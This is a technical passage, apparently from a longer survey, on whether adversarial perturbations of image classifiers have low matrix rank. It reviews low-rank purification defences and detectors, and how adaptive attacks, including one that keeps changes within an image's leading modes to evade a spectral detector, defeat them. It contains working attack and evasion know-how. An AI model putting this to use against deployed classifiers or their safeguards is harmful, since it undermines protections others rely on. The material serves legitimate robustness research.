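Taking signs preserves rank one. If a channel of g has entries aᵢbⱼ, then sign(aᵢbⱼ) = sign(aᵢ)·sign(bⱼ), which is still a column pattern times a row pattern. But taking signs can raise the rank of a rank-two matrix. For example, the N×N matrix with entries i − j + 0.5, where i is the row number and j the column number, has rank two because it is the sum of a matrix that varies only from row to row and one that varies only from column to column. Its entries are positive on and below the main diagonal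 and negative above it. For N = 4, the rows of the sign pattern are (1, −1, −1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, 1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, 1, 1). Subtracting each row from the next leaves a single 2, in a different column each time. Together with the first row, these differences span the whole space, so the sign pattern has full rank.

At N = 32, taking signs raises the exact rank from 2 to 32 but the effective rank only from about 2 to about 10. The singular values of the sign pattern are 1/sin((2k − 1)π/64) for k from 1 to 32, and the two largest, both about 20.4, hold 81% of the squared norm. Taking signs can also lower the rank. A matrix with 6 on the diagonal and 5 everywhere else has full rank, but all its signs are positive, so its sign pattern has rank one.

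The same example shows how taking signs can increase the number of dimensions that gradients span. Each row of the 32×32 matrix can be treated as the gradient for a different 32-pixel image. Every row is a weighted sum of two patterns, (1, 1, …, 1) and (1, 2, …, 32), so the gradients span two dimensions, but their sign vectors span all 32.

The measurements by Kazemi and colleagues are consistent with this. Their single-step FGSM attacks, which are pure sign patterns apart from any clipping, had an estimated effective rank of about 16 on networks with ten classes. If the number of classes limited matrix rank, the figure could not exceed 10. Savostianova and colleagues avoid the sign step by normalising the gradient in the ℓ2 norm, but they do not prove that the perturbations have low rank.

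### Singular vectors that are whole images

Several papers find low-dimensional structure in gradients by applying the SVD to matrices much larger than a single channel. The singular vectors of these matrices are whole images, not modes inside one channel. The table compares the matrices for 224×224 colour images.

| Matrix | Size | A right or left singular vector in pixel space | Meaning of few large singular values |
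|---|---|---|---|
| One channel of δ | 224 × 224 | a row or column pattern of 224 numbers | one perturbation has few strong modes |
| Jacobian of the class scores | 1,000 × 150,528 | a whole colour image | few directions strongly affect the scores near one image |
| Perturbations of n images, one per column | 150,528 × n | a whole colour image | many perturbations share few directions |

The last kind of matrix appears in *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), which introduced perturbations that each fool a network on most images. To explain why these perturbations exist, the researchers computed a minimal perturbation for each of many ImageNet images, scaled each to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix. For a two-class linear model, this matrix has rank one because all the minimal perturbations point along the same line. For CaffeNet, an early convolutional network, the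 singular values fell quickly, while those of a matrix with random columns fell slowly.

The researchers then drew a random vector from the span of the top 100 singular vectors and gave it an ℓ2 norm of 2,000, about 4% of the norm of a typical image. This vector changed the prediction on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole space. A perturbation optimised to be universal changed 85% of predictions at the same norm. These results are good evidence that perturbations of different images share directions, but the researchers did not measure the matrix rank of any perturbation.

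*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) gives a theorem for two-class models that explains why such shared directions are useful. The gradient at each image is scaled to length 1, and V is the subspace spanned by the k strongest directions of these gradients. If V holds a share s of their total squared length, then for any α below √s, at most (1 − s)/(1 − α²) of the images have a gradient with length less than α inside V. With s = 0.9 and α = 0.5, at least about 87% of images have half or more of their gradient's length inside V. If the model is nearly linear around those images, an attacker restricted to V needs a perturbation at most about twice as large as an unrestricted attacker does. A random 100-dimensional subspace of ImageNet's 150,528 dimensions would typically contain only about 2.6% of a gradient's length.

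However, the linear picture leaves out the curvature of the decision boundary. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) links universal perturbations to a shared low-dimensional subspace in which the boundary curves in a particular way, and reports that computed universal perturbations point along strongly curved directions.

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, compute universal perturbations from the Jacobian of a hidden layer instead of the class scores, expecting that a large disturbance there will spread through the network and change the prediction. They stack the Jacobians of a batch of images into one matrix J and look for the ε that maximises ‖Jε‖_q at a fixed ‖ε‖_p. With p = q = 2, the solution is the leading right singular vector of J. They choose p = ∞ and q = 10, and their iterative method then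 ends each step by taking signs, so every pixel value changes by the maximum allowed amount.

With 64 images and an ℓ∞ norm of 10 on the 0–255 scale, their best perturbation changed about 60% of VGG-19's predictions on 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The best results were 52% for VGG-16 and 44% for ResNet-50. With only 16 images, the result for VGG-19 was still 56%. The perturbations resembled the edge-like images that strongly activate early layers, and attacks based on layers near the input tended to work best.

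Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024), in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, ran the method on nine other networks with 256 images and the same budget. After tuning the layer and q, they obtained fooling rates from 13% to 50%, lower than in earlier tests, including 26% for a vision transformer. They also developed a version with the same objective that may change only 5% of the pixels but can change each of them by much more. It usually produced scattered pixels or small patches. Scattered pixels tend to have high matrix rank, because few of the rows are multiples of one another. The constraint on the attack can therefore affect the perturbation's rank as much as the Jacobian does.

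*Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025) uses the singular vectors of a Jacobian based on the class scores for targeted attacks, which try to produce a chosen answer. Its method, RisingAttacK, tries to make K chosen classes the model's top K predictions in a given order. Each requirement that one score exceed another becomes a linear constraint, and the gradients of these score differences form the rows of a matrix A. Any part of δ outside the row space of A adds to the norm without changing the linearised constraints, so the method drops it. This leaves a small optimisation problem over the coefficients of A's right singular vectors, about six for each target class.

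The method then recomputes the Jacobian and repeats, for up to 60 rounds. With one target class on ResNet-50, it succeeded 99.9% of the time with a mean ℓ2 norm of 0.61, compared with 1.44 for QuadAttacK, the previous best method. With 20 ordered targets, both methods succeeded about 83% of the time, with norms of 3.7 for this method and 10.1 for QuadAttacK. Searching the row space is therefore very useful, but the final perturbation combines singular vectors from many Jacobians, and the method also clips pixels and caps the largest 0.5% of the changes. Each singular vector is itself an image of 150,528 numbers, and each of its channels can have any rank up to 224.

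### Reasons why a gradient might still have low rank

The architecture of convolutional networks is one possible reason for low rank. A convolution applies the same small filter at every position, so it turns a sinusoidal wave into another wave of the same frequency. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, use this to analyse stacks of convolutional layers without activation functions, assuming that filters move one pixel at a time and that images wrap around at the edges. They prove that such a stack has a full set of right singular vectors that are each a single two-dimensional Fourier wave, with a separate weight for each colour channel. The result also holds with normalisation layers and a skip connection.

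In complex form, such a wave is a column wave times a row wave, so its matrix has rank one. Its real form has rank at most two, because cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. For a layer whose filters move s pixels at a time, each singular vector mixes waves from s column frequencies and s row frequencies, so its real form has rank at most 2s.

Even in this linear setting, the gradient of a class score need not have low rank, because it is a weighted sum of many singular vectors, with weights that depend on the later layers. The identity-matrix model above counts as a convolutional network here, with a filter that copies each pixel and then a layer that sums the diagonal. Low rank would require a few frequencies to dominate, and the proof does not establish that they do. Tsuzuku and Sato also caution that the linear approximation may fail in deep networks.

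In their experiments, adding a single Fourier wave to every image changed about 40% of predictions across various ImageNet networks at an ℓ∞ norm of 10/255, and about 70% at 20/255. These perturbations have rank at most two per channel before clipping, so the results support the narrower claim that two modes can be enough to fool a network on many images. However, the waves came from a search over frequencies, so these results do not show that PGD finds perturbations of this kind.

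Smoothness is another possible cause of low rank. If a channel of the gradient contains only waves with at most K cycles across its width, every row is a weighted sum of the same 2K + 1 patterns, so the rank is at most 2K + 1. For K = 10, the rank is at most 21 out of a possible 224. The bound is certain, but whether gradients are that smooth is an empirical question, and the evidence suggests that those of ordinary networks are not. Liu and colleagues describe raw gradients as noisy, and *DUNE* found that about half the energy of its PGD perturbations lay at high frequencies.

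Adversarially trained networks may have smoother gradients, which would fit the lower nuclear norms that Savostianova and colleagues measured on them. Jere and colleagues attribute different image features to adversarially trained and standard networks. This makes a difference in gradient rank plausible, but their evidence concerns the rank of images, which need not determine the rank of gradients. For example, the identity-matrix model has the same full-rank gradient for a uniform grey image as for a detailed photograph.

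A gradient can also have low rank because it is confined to a small part of the image. If it is zero outside a box of 40×60 pixels, at most 40 rows are non-zero and the rank is at most 40. This bound always holds, but real gradients are rarely zero everywhere outside the object. Liu and colleagues multiply gradients by maps of the pixels that matter most to the prediction before they construct their search space, which would be unnecessary if the gradients were already confined to those pixels. Small non-zero values across the rest of the channel can make the exact rank full while barely changing the share of the norm in the leading modes. Localisation could therefore help explain why perturbations are more concentrated in those modes than noise is, even when their exact rank is full.

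## Why do many defences treat adversarial noise as high-rank?

Many defences treat adversarial noise as high-rank because most of a photograph's squared norm is in a few singular modes, while an attack causes large relative changes in the weak ones. If the weak modes contain mostly noise, a defender can delete them and classify what is left. This reasoning is about the image's modes, so it can hold even when the perturbation itself has only a few strong modes. In tests, such defences restored much of a classifier's accuracy against attacks that ignored the defence, but far less against those designed to account for it.

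### The low rank of photographs

*ME-Net* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) counted how many singular values account for 90% of an image's squared norm. The count was below 5 for the vast majority of images in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). It was around 10 for Tiny-ImageNet, whose images measure 64×64 pixels.

Brightness alone accounts for much of the apparent low rank of images. A uniform grey image has rank one, and since pixel values are never negative, every photograph contains a large uniform component. In a channel with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.25, the first mode must hold at least 0.5²/(0.5² + 0.25²) = 80% of the squared norm, whatever the picture shows. All the detail that distinguishes a cat from a dog is in the other 20%, and a 90% threshold can leave out half of that. A low mode count therefore does not mean that a classifier can do without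 the remaining modes.

### Three ways to delete the weak modes

Entezari (2020), in *TENSORSHIELD*, compresses several images at once. A batch of colour images forms an array with four indices: image i, pixel position j and k, and colour channel l. The defence replaces it with a tensor train, a chain of smaller arrays:

X(i, j, k, l) ≈ Σ G₁(i, r₁) G₂(r₁, j, r₂) G₃(r₂, k, r₃) G₄(r₃, l),

where the sum runs over r₁, r₂ and r₃. Entezari leaves the first and last links at full size, so only the middle one, with R values of r₂, compresses anything. In matrix terms, the defence stacks the images on top of one another, places their colour channels side by side, and limits the rank of the resulting large matrix to R. Every row of every image is then a weighted sum of the same R patterns, and no channel has a rank above R.

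With five images and R = 90, a ResNet-50 classified 51.5% of ImageNet validation images correctly under PGD, compared with 11.1% without the defence. Accuracy was 49.8% with single images at R = 40, and 44.6% with an earlier defence based on JPEG compression. The attacks were not adapted to the defence. Entezari does not report accuracy on clean images, so it is unclear how much accuracy is lost to the compression itself.

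Cho, Jun and colleagues (2020), in *Applying Tensor Decomposition for the Robustness against Adversarial Attack*, apply their defence to each image separately. One version uses the CP decomposition, which writes an image as a sum of r terms. Each term is the product of a column pattern, a row pattern and a set of three channel weights, so no channel has rank above r. They chose r = 8 for CIFAR-10. The other version uses the Tucker decomposition, which combines separate sets of row and column patterns through a small core array. They also tested both versions with a small network that repairs lost detail.

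On CIFAR-10, four attacks reduced a ResNet-101's accuracy to 0%, and the CP version restored it to between 92% and 95%. Accuracy on clean images fell by about one percentage point, from 98.9%. On ImageNet, CP restored accuracy to between 61% and 76%, compared with 76.3% on clean images.

These results look much better than Entezari's, but the attacks were probably easier to undo. Cho and colleagues looked for small perturbations and tried 100 strengths for the single-step attack, apparently keeping the weakest that worked. An image perturbed this way lies just past the decision boundary, so almost any disturbance may push it back. Their CIFAR-10 results fit this explanation, since accuracy recovered most against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. They consider these attacks more powerful, but both are designed to make the smallest possible change.

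ME-Net, the defence of Yang and colleagues, keeps each pixel of an image with probability p and sets the others to zero. It then reconstructs the image by finding the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm that approximately matches the kept pixels, a standard way to fill in a low-rank matrix with missing entries. A faster version instead computes the SVD of the masked image and discards the small singular values. The random mask is meant to break up the attack's structure, and the low-rank reconstruction is meant to recover the picture. The classifier trains on ten masked and reconstructed copies of each image, and ME-Net applies one new random mask to each test image.

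On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with ME-Net reached 94.9% accuracy on clean images, slightly above the 93.4% for an ordinary network. Its accuracy was 91.3% against 40-step PGD perturbations computed on a separately trained network. White-box attacks were harder to construct because the reconstruction step has no usable gradient. Yang and colleagues therefore used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the preprocessing in the forward pass but computes the gradient as if the preprocessing left the image unchanged. A 1,000-step BPDA attack reduced accuracy to 40.8%. Combined with adversarial training, ME-Net kept 52.8%, compared with 45.0% for adversarial training alone.

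### Attackers who know the defence

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defences, including ME-Net, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), and substantially lowered the accuracy of all of them. They found that the original attack on ME-Net did not handle the random masks well. A gradient computed with one mask applies to one masked copy of the image, but the defence draws a new mask when it classifies the result, so they averaged the gradient over 40 random masks at every step.

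This lowered the accuracy of the version of ME-Net that needs less computation from 35% to 15%, and that of its adversarially trained variant from 50% to 32%. The nuclear-norm version fell to 13%. Adversarial training without ME-Net gives the same network more than 40% accuracy under attack, so adding ME-Net made the classifier less robust. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the attack used in training was too weak to make the network robust to a stronger one.

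They also found little evidence that low-rank reconstruction caused the remaining robustness. On CIFAR-10, the version that needs less compute returned the masked image almost unchanged instead of reconstructing the picture. When they attacked the trained classifier without any preprocessing, they could not push its accuracy below 10% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, where an ordinary network's accuracy normally falls to about zero. At least part of the robustness therefore came from training on damaged images.

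Cho and colleagues argued that their defence would withstand a white-box attacker because the decomposition starts from random numbers each time and has no fixed weights to attack, but they did not test this. ME-Net's reconstruction step has no trained weights either, and attackers overcame its random masks by averaging over them. A random starting point should hinder an attacker even less, because a fit that converges well will return nearly the same image each time.

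Truncation by frequency has been no more effective. One of the thirteen defences keeps only the largest coefficients of an image's cosine transform, and was meant to stop attacks that change few pixels. Tramèr and colleagues computed gradients through the whole procedure and fooled the classifier by changing a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 for an undefended model.

Developers of later defences no longer present ME-Net as secure. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), the developers of Sabre, a somewhat similar defence, acknowledge that AutoAttack had broken ME-Net and say they used ME-Net only for comparison.

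Researchers are still developing tensor defences and now pay more attention to why simple truncation falls short. Lin, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation*, point out that an ordinary tensor fit minimises the distance to the attacked image, the only image the defender has, so a better fit restores more of the perturbation. They add that perturbations behave "more like features than noise", which makes them hard to separate from the picture.

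Their method first fits a low-resolution copy of the image, then increases the resolution in stages. At each stage, it penalises departures from the enlarged coarse version and allows for a small worst-case disturbance between its reconstruction and the attacked image. They report that its average robust accuracy across attacks with different norms is 26.45% higher than that of adversarial training. They also argue that a method without fixed parameters is harder to attack, but ME-Net's reconstruction step had no fixed parameters either.

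In *Robust Vision-Language Models via Tensor Decomposition*, Patel, Allie and colleagues (2025) truncate the internal features of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, rather than the image itself. Under 10-step PGD, this raised the share of searches that ranked the correct match first from 7.5% to 19.8% on Flickr30K and from 3.8% to 11.9% on COCO. The recovery is partial, and they note that more advanced attacks remain untested.

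*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defence combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness against the attacks that matter for deployed models. It lists adversarial training as one of the few methods that still work when attackers know the defence, but notes that it scales poorly and lowers accuracy on clean images.

### Low-rank attacks on ME-Net

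If a defence rebuilds images in low-rank form, a low-rank perturbation might pass through it more easily than an ordinary one. Kazemi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with their nuclear-norm attack, which favours perturbations with few strong modes. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly. The PGD attack used 20 steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Network | Clean | Nuclear-norm attack, radius 1 | Nuclear-norm attack, radius 3 | PGD |
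|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 with ME-Net | 93.45 | 29.66 | 4.01 | 4.99 |
| WideResNet with ME-Net | 95.27 | 40.09 | 16.04 | 12.73 |
| ResNet-50 with ME-Net | 92.09 | 47.66 | 17.81 | 9.14 |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 81.25 | 44.28 | 3.06 | 49.95 |

The low-rank attack had no special advantage against ME-Net. At radius 3, it beat PGD by one percentage point on ResNet-18 and did worse on the other two networks. It also probably used much larger perturbations. On the adversarially trained ResNet-18, the mean ℓ2 norm was 3.37 for the radius-3 attack and 1.68 for PGD. Kazemi and colleagues did not publish the norms for ME-Net, but if the gap there was similar, the low-rank attack needed about twice the norm to achieve roughly the same effect.

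At radius 1 the two attacks are closer in size. The low-rank attack was more effective than PGD on the adversarially trained ResNet-18, but much less effective against ME-Net. If ME-Net mainly removed high-rank noise, one would expect the opposite. One reason may be that the adversarially trained network was trained on PGD examples, which gives any other kind of attack an advantage against it.

PGD also lowered accuracy far more here than in the original ME-Net tests, where accuracy was still 40.8% after 1,000 steps. Kazemi and colleagues trained their own copies of the defence, so the absolute figures may not be comparable, but attacks on the same copy can still be compared.

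Yang and colleagues had tried another low-rank attack, which projects the gradient onto the space of the image's leading modes. It left ME-Net with 64.9% accuracy, so it was much weaker than the unrestricted attack. Unlike the nuclear-norm attack, which can use any row and column patterns, the projected attack has to reuse those of the image.

### The perturbation's modes and the image's modes

The effect of truncation depends on how the perturbation's patterns relate to those of the image. Suppose an N×M channel X has exactly k modes. Put its column patterns into a matrix U and its row patterns into a matrix V. If δ is small compared with the weakest of the k singular values, truncating X + δ to k modes removes approximately

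(I − UUᵀ) δ (I − VVᵀ).

This is the part of δ whose columns are perpendicular to all of the image's column patterns and whose rows are perpendicular to all of its row patterns. The formula does not include the rank of δ.

For example, a uniform grey 4×4 image has one mode, which is constant across all rows and columns. The table compares three faint perturbations of this image, all with the same ℓ2 norm, after truncating the perturbed image to one mode.

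| | Vertical stripes | Checkerboard | Main diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of δ | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Share of squared norm removed | 0% | 100% | 75% |

Adding vertical stripes to the grey image gives another image with identical rows. This image still has rank one, so truncation leaves the stripes unchanged. The checkerboard adds a second, weaker mode, which truncation removes completely. The diagonal has the highest possible rank, but truncation keeps a quarter of its squared norm.

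The two views of adversarial noise are therefore compatible. A perturbation can have most of its norm in a few of its own modes and still lie mostly outside the image's leading modes, as the checkerboard does. Random noise also lies mostly outside them. On average, the formula removes a share (1 − k/N)(1 − k/M) of its squared norm, which is 71% for a CIFAR-10 channel with five modes. To show that attacks fall disproportionately in an image's weak modes, one would have to compare the share removed from PGD perturbations with the share removed from noise.

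Truncation gives limited protection against an attacker who expects it, because the perturbations that survive form a space of k(N + M − k) dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 channel truncated to eight modes, that is 448 out of 1,024, which still leaves the attacker many perturbations to search.

### Detecting attacks in the tail of the spectrum

A defender can also keep the weak modes and use them to detect attacks. Kumar's detector adds up the squares of an image's singular values, starting at the position where the values fall below 1% of the largest one in 95% of training images. It flags the image if the sum is outside the 5th to 95th percentile range for clean training images. The detector caught every attacked MNIST image and most attacked CIFAR-10 images.

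The perfect score on MNIST is probably due largely to the dataset. The digits sit inside blank margins, and a blank row or column adds nothing to the rank, so many singular values are zero apart from rounding error, which is why Kumar's lower threshold for MNIST is about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶. Almost any change to the margins would raise these values, whether or not it fooled a classifier.

On CIFAR-10, the detector caught fewer images as the attacks became stronger. For FGSM, detection fell from 90% at a budget of 0.01 to 81% at 0.3. This is hard to explain if attacks simply put their norm into the weak modes, because a larger attack should then be easier to catch.

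Mirsky's bound explains why the detector missed attacks with a budget of 0.0001. A CIFAR-10 perturbation of that size has an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.0055, so it can change the square root of the detector's sum by at most 0.0055. That change is small compared with the square root of the upper threshold, which is 0.089.

An attacker who knows the detector can avoid it at larger budgets too. Any perturbation of the form UₖCVₖᵀ, where Uₖ and Vₖ hold the image's top k column and row patterns and C is any k×k matrix, changes only the top k modes. The weak singular values stay unchanged as long as C keeps the leading ones above them and no pixel needs clipping. With k = 20 on CIFAR-10, the attacker can still choose 400 numbers in each channel.

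The projected attack on ME-Net was of this general kind. It was weaker than an unrestricted attack, but it still reduced accuracy from 94.9% to 64.9%. Similarly, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* cites work by Carlini and Wagner in which attackers evaded all ten proposed detection methods by adapting to them.

### Which image modes classifiers use

Deleting weak modes can also lower accuracy, because ordinary classifiers use them. Jere and colleagues truncated 1,000 ImageNet photographs to every possible rank and classified the results. The accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 rose sharply between rank 50 and rank 100 and then levelled off. People can barely see what the modes in this range add to the picture. On CIFAR-10, accuracy levelled off at around rank 15.

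Adversarially trained networks needed fewer modes. Their accuracy rose much faster at low ranks and did not depend in the same way on modes 50 to 100. They beat ordinary networks by more than 20 percentage points on heavily truncated images from both datasets, but were less accurate on complete images.

Jere and colleagues also trained networks on incomplete images. A CIFAR-10 network trained only on images without their three largest modes still classified 28% of normal test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The weak modes therefore contain information about the class. When the training images lacked their ten largest modes, accuracy fell to 11%.

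Training on the leading modes alone gave mixed results. The attacks used 20-step PGD with an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255 to make the network predict a chosen wrong class. On ImageNet, training on rank-30 images lowered the attack's success rate from 95.9% to 73.2%, but also lowered clean accuracy from 78.4% to 69.1%. On CIFAR-10, training on rank-5 images barely affected the attack, which still succeeded 99.3% of the time. A network trained on low-rank images can evidently still respond to other patterns that an attacker adds.

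A defender of an ordinary ImageNet network must therefore trade accuracy for noise removal. Keeping 100 of a channel's 224 modes preserves most of the accuracy, but by the formula above it removes only about (124/224)² = 31% of the squared norm of small random noise, and even less if the image's weaker modes are not zero. Keeping 50 modes would remove about 60%, but it would also discard the modes that the network most visibly relies on.

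### Singular modes and spatial frequencies

Papers on these defences often treat high rank and high frequency as the same thing. The JPEG-based defence relies on the observation that attacks add high frequencies, and Entezari concludes from this that deleting high-rank components should remove them. Patel and colleagues found that low ranks worked best in their defence and took this to confirm that perturbations appear as high frequencies in the model's features. Their experiment can't show this because it varied only the rank.

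Shuffling the rows and columns of a perturbation can change its spatial frequency without changing its rank. If P and Q are matrices that reorder rows and columns, PδQ has the same singular values as δ, because reordering preserves lengths and angles. Take a perturbation in which every row is (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1), which is one slow cycle across eight pixels. Reordering the columns can turn every row into (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1), the fastest alternation possible. Both versions have rank one and the same ℓ2, ℓ∞ and nuclear norms. If a smooth pattern varies in both directions, shuffling its rows and columns at random makes it look like noise.

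Shuffling an image, truncating it and then undoing the shuffle gives the same result as truncating it directly. But a frequency filter treats the original and shuffled images very differently, and so does a convolutional network, because its small filters respond to neighbouring pixels.

An image that contains only low frequencies must have low rank, by the same argument as for smooth gradients, but a low-rank image can contain any frequency. The checkerboard, for example, has rank one and the highest possible frequency in both directions. Averaging each 2×2 block of pixels removes it from any image, but truncation removes it only if the image does not already contain similar patterns.

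According to Jere and colleagues, studies by Yin and by Wang and their respective colleagues propose that perturbations of non-robust networks lie in the high frequencies. The face-recognition attacks in *DUNE* had only about half of their energy at high frequencies. Using 512 ImageNet images, Lin and colleagues found that the distribution of perturbation values came closer to a normal distribution as they shrank the images by averaging neighbouring pixels. This makes the remaining noise easier for a standard tensor fit to suppress, but it does not show which frequencies the original attack used.

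Rank and frequency can still be correlated in practice. The strongest modes of the *DUNE* perturbations were also the smoother ones, so keeping only those modes would smooth the perturbation. This results from the patterns this attack produced, and low rank does not itself require smoothness.

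## How well does PGD work when it is restricted to low rank?

PGD loses only a little strength when it is limited to a few singular modes with the same ℓ2 budget. Against one strongly defended CIFAR-10 network, a version limited to rank 3 out of 32 changed about three quarters as many predictions as ordinary PGD, and a version limited to rank 16 changed 93% as many. The rank-3 result is more informative than the rank-16 result, which is weak evidence of special structure because an attacker would lose about as little at that rank if the gradients were pure noise.

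### How LoRa-PGD works

Savostianova and colleagues modelled their attack, LoRa-PGD, on LoRA (Low-Rank Adaptation), which fine-tunes large language models by adding the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. For each N×M colour channel and a chosen rank r, LoRa-PGD keeps an N×r matrix U and an r×M matrix V, and makes the perturbation proportional to UV, so no channel can have a rank above r. The columns of U are column patterns and the rows of V are row patterns. Unlike the patterns in an SVD, these need not be perpendicular to one another.

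At every step the attack multiplies the matrices in each channel, scales the resulting three-channel array to the budget τ, adds it to the image X and clips the pixel values to the valid range:

X̃ = clip(X + τ · UV/‖UV‖₂).

It then computes how the loss at X̃ changes with U and V, scales each of these two gradients to length 1, and adds them to U and V. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the product UV in one channel, the chain rule gives

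∂L/∂U = GVᵀ and ∂L/∂V = UᵀG.

With r = 1, for example, the derivative for the i-th entry of the column pattern is the dot product of the i-th row of G and the current row pattern. Most of the computation is in running the network forwards and backwards, which is the same as in PGD. LoRa-PGD only adds a few small matrix products.

A step changes UV mainly by multiples of GVᵀV, which is built from the existing row patterns, and UUᵀG, which is built from the existing column patterns. A mode whose row and column patterns are both new can enter only through the product of the two updates. The attack therefore depends more on its starting patterns than PGD does on its starting point.

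The normalisation also makes successive steps turn U and V through smaller angles. Scaling U does not change UV/‖UV‖₂, so the gradient for U is always perpendicular to U, and the same holds for V. Each unit step therefore adds 1 to the squared length of the matrix. If U starts at length 1, the first step turns it by 45° and the tenth by about 18°.

### Starting points and clipping

Savostianova and colleagues tried three ways to initialise the attack. Random initialisation fills one matrix with Gaussian noise and the other with zeros, so their product is zero and the attack begins at the unperturbed image. The code must therefore avoid dividing by zero when it normalises the product. If V is the zero matrix, the gradient for U is GVᵀ = 0, so only V changes at first. The first non-zero perturbation is then proportional to UUᵀG, which replaces each column of the gradient G with a combination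 of the r random columns of U. For a pure-noise 32×32 gradient at rank 3, this perturbation raises the loss by only about 29% as much as an unrestricted step of the same length, so later steps have to improve on these random columns.

The other two starts use FGSM, the single-step sign attack. In transfer initialisation, the attacker computes FGSM on the ordinary network for the dataset, truncates the result to rank r with an SVD, and uses it as the starting point against the other networks. In warm-up initialisation, the attacker computes FGSM on the target network. PGD received the same starting points without truncation. The choice of starting point made no difference to PGD but noticeably affected LoRa-PGD.

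The rank limit applies to UV, not to the change the network receives after clipping. For example, adding 0.1 to every pixel of a 4×4 image is a rank-one perturbation. If the image has white pixels (value 1) on the main diagonal and 0.5 everywhere else, clipping holds the diagonal at 1, so the applied change is 0 on the diagonal and 0.1 elsewhere. This change has rank 4 and an effective rank of 3.

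Clipping can raise the rank by at most the number of rows that contain a clipped pixel. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 0.5 changes a typical pixel value by about 0.009, so clipping should raise the rank most in images with many pure black or white pixels. Anyone who has the image can still store U and V and repeat the clipping later.

### Results at equal ℓ2 norm

Savostianova and colleagues ran each attack once, for 10 steps, on 5,000 test images per dataset, with τ = 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and τ = 0.25 for ImageNet. They tested ranks from 10% to 50% of full rank (3, 6, 10, 13 and 16 on CIFAR-10). For each dataset they used one ordinary network and four adversarially trained ones from the *RobustBench* collection, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain as part of a public benchmark of defended networks.

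The table shows the percentage of predictions that stayed the same under attack, for six of the ten networks. Lower values mean a stronger attack. Names such as Wang2023 are the benchmark's labels for adversarially trained networks.

| Network | PGD | Rank 10%, random start | Rank 50%, random start | Rank 50%, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 1.8 | 8.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Wang2023 | 85.0 | 88.6 | 86.1 | 85.7 |
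| CIFAR-10, Rice2020 | 69.8 | 75.2 | 71.7 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet, Wong2020 | 30.4 | 35.5 | 34.2 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet, Salman2020 | 39.9 | 45.5 | 43.8 | 42.6 |

PGD was stronger than LoRa-PGD against all eight adversarially trained networks, at every rank and with every starting method. LoRa-PGD was stronger only against the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, in 7 of 15 settings, and it tied with PGD in four settings against the ordinary ImageNet network. Savostianova and colleagues accurately write that LoRa-PGD often performs comparably to PGD and sometimes better, but the better results all come from that CIFAR-10 network, which has almost no resistance to either attack.

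Some of the differences are also too small to interpret. The gap between 1.7% and 1.8% is five images out of 5,000. Transfer and warm-up initialisation are the same procedure for an ordinary network, yet their published results differ by up to 0.1 percentage points, which suggests roughly how much results vary between runs. The gap for LoRa-PGD's best result, 0.9% against 1.8% with a transfer start at half rank, is much larger.

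PGD can produce every perturbation that LoRa-PGD can, so a perfect unrestricted attack would never do worse. When LoRa-PGD does better, PGD has failed to find the best perturbation in ten steps, so even a clear advantage would not mean that low-rank perturbations are stronger.

The choice of initialisation matters most on ImageNet. Warm-up initialisation reduced the gap to PGD from 3.8 to 2.2 percentage points against Wong2020 at half rank, and from 1.1 to 0.7 against Wang2023. These comparisons all hold the ℓ2 norm fixed, but LoRa-PGD does better than PGD when their perturbations have equal nuclear norms.

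### How much should a rank limit cost?

A first-order calculation estimates how much the low-rank restriction weakens the attack. A small perturbation δ raises the loss by approximately ⟨G, δ⟩, the sum of the entrywise products of the gradient G and δ. An unrestricted attacker with an ℓ2 budget τ steps along G and raises the loss by about τ‖G‖₂.

Now suppose δ may have rank at most r. Von Neumann's trace inequality limits the gain by the singular values of the two matrices:

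⟨G, δ⟩ ≤ σ₁(G)σ₁(δ) + … + σᵣ(G)σᵣ(δ).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most τ√(σ₁(G)² + … + σᵣ(G)²). The attacker reaches this limit by truncating G to its top r modes and scaling the result to length τ. If these modes hold a share p of the squared norm of G, the rank-limited step keeps a fraction √p of the full gain. Discarding half of the squared norm reduces the gain by only 29%, because the remaining modes are scaled up to length τ.

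The value of p for noise follows from the quarter-circle law, which also gave the earlier noise baseline for effective rank. Bordenave and Chafaï (2011), in *Around the circular law*, state that the limit is the same whatever distribution of finite variance the entries share, so it covers random signs as well as Gaussian noise. With the mean square of the singular values set to 1, their density at s is √(4 − s²)/π, for s between 0 and 2. Integrating this density from a cutoff up to 2 gives the fraction q of modes above the cutoff. Integrating s² times the density gives their share of the squared norm. With the cutoff written as 2cos(a/2), the two integrals are

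q = (a − sin a)/π and p = (a − ½ sin 2a)/π.

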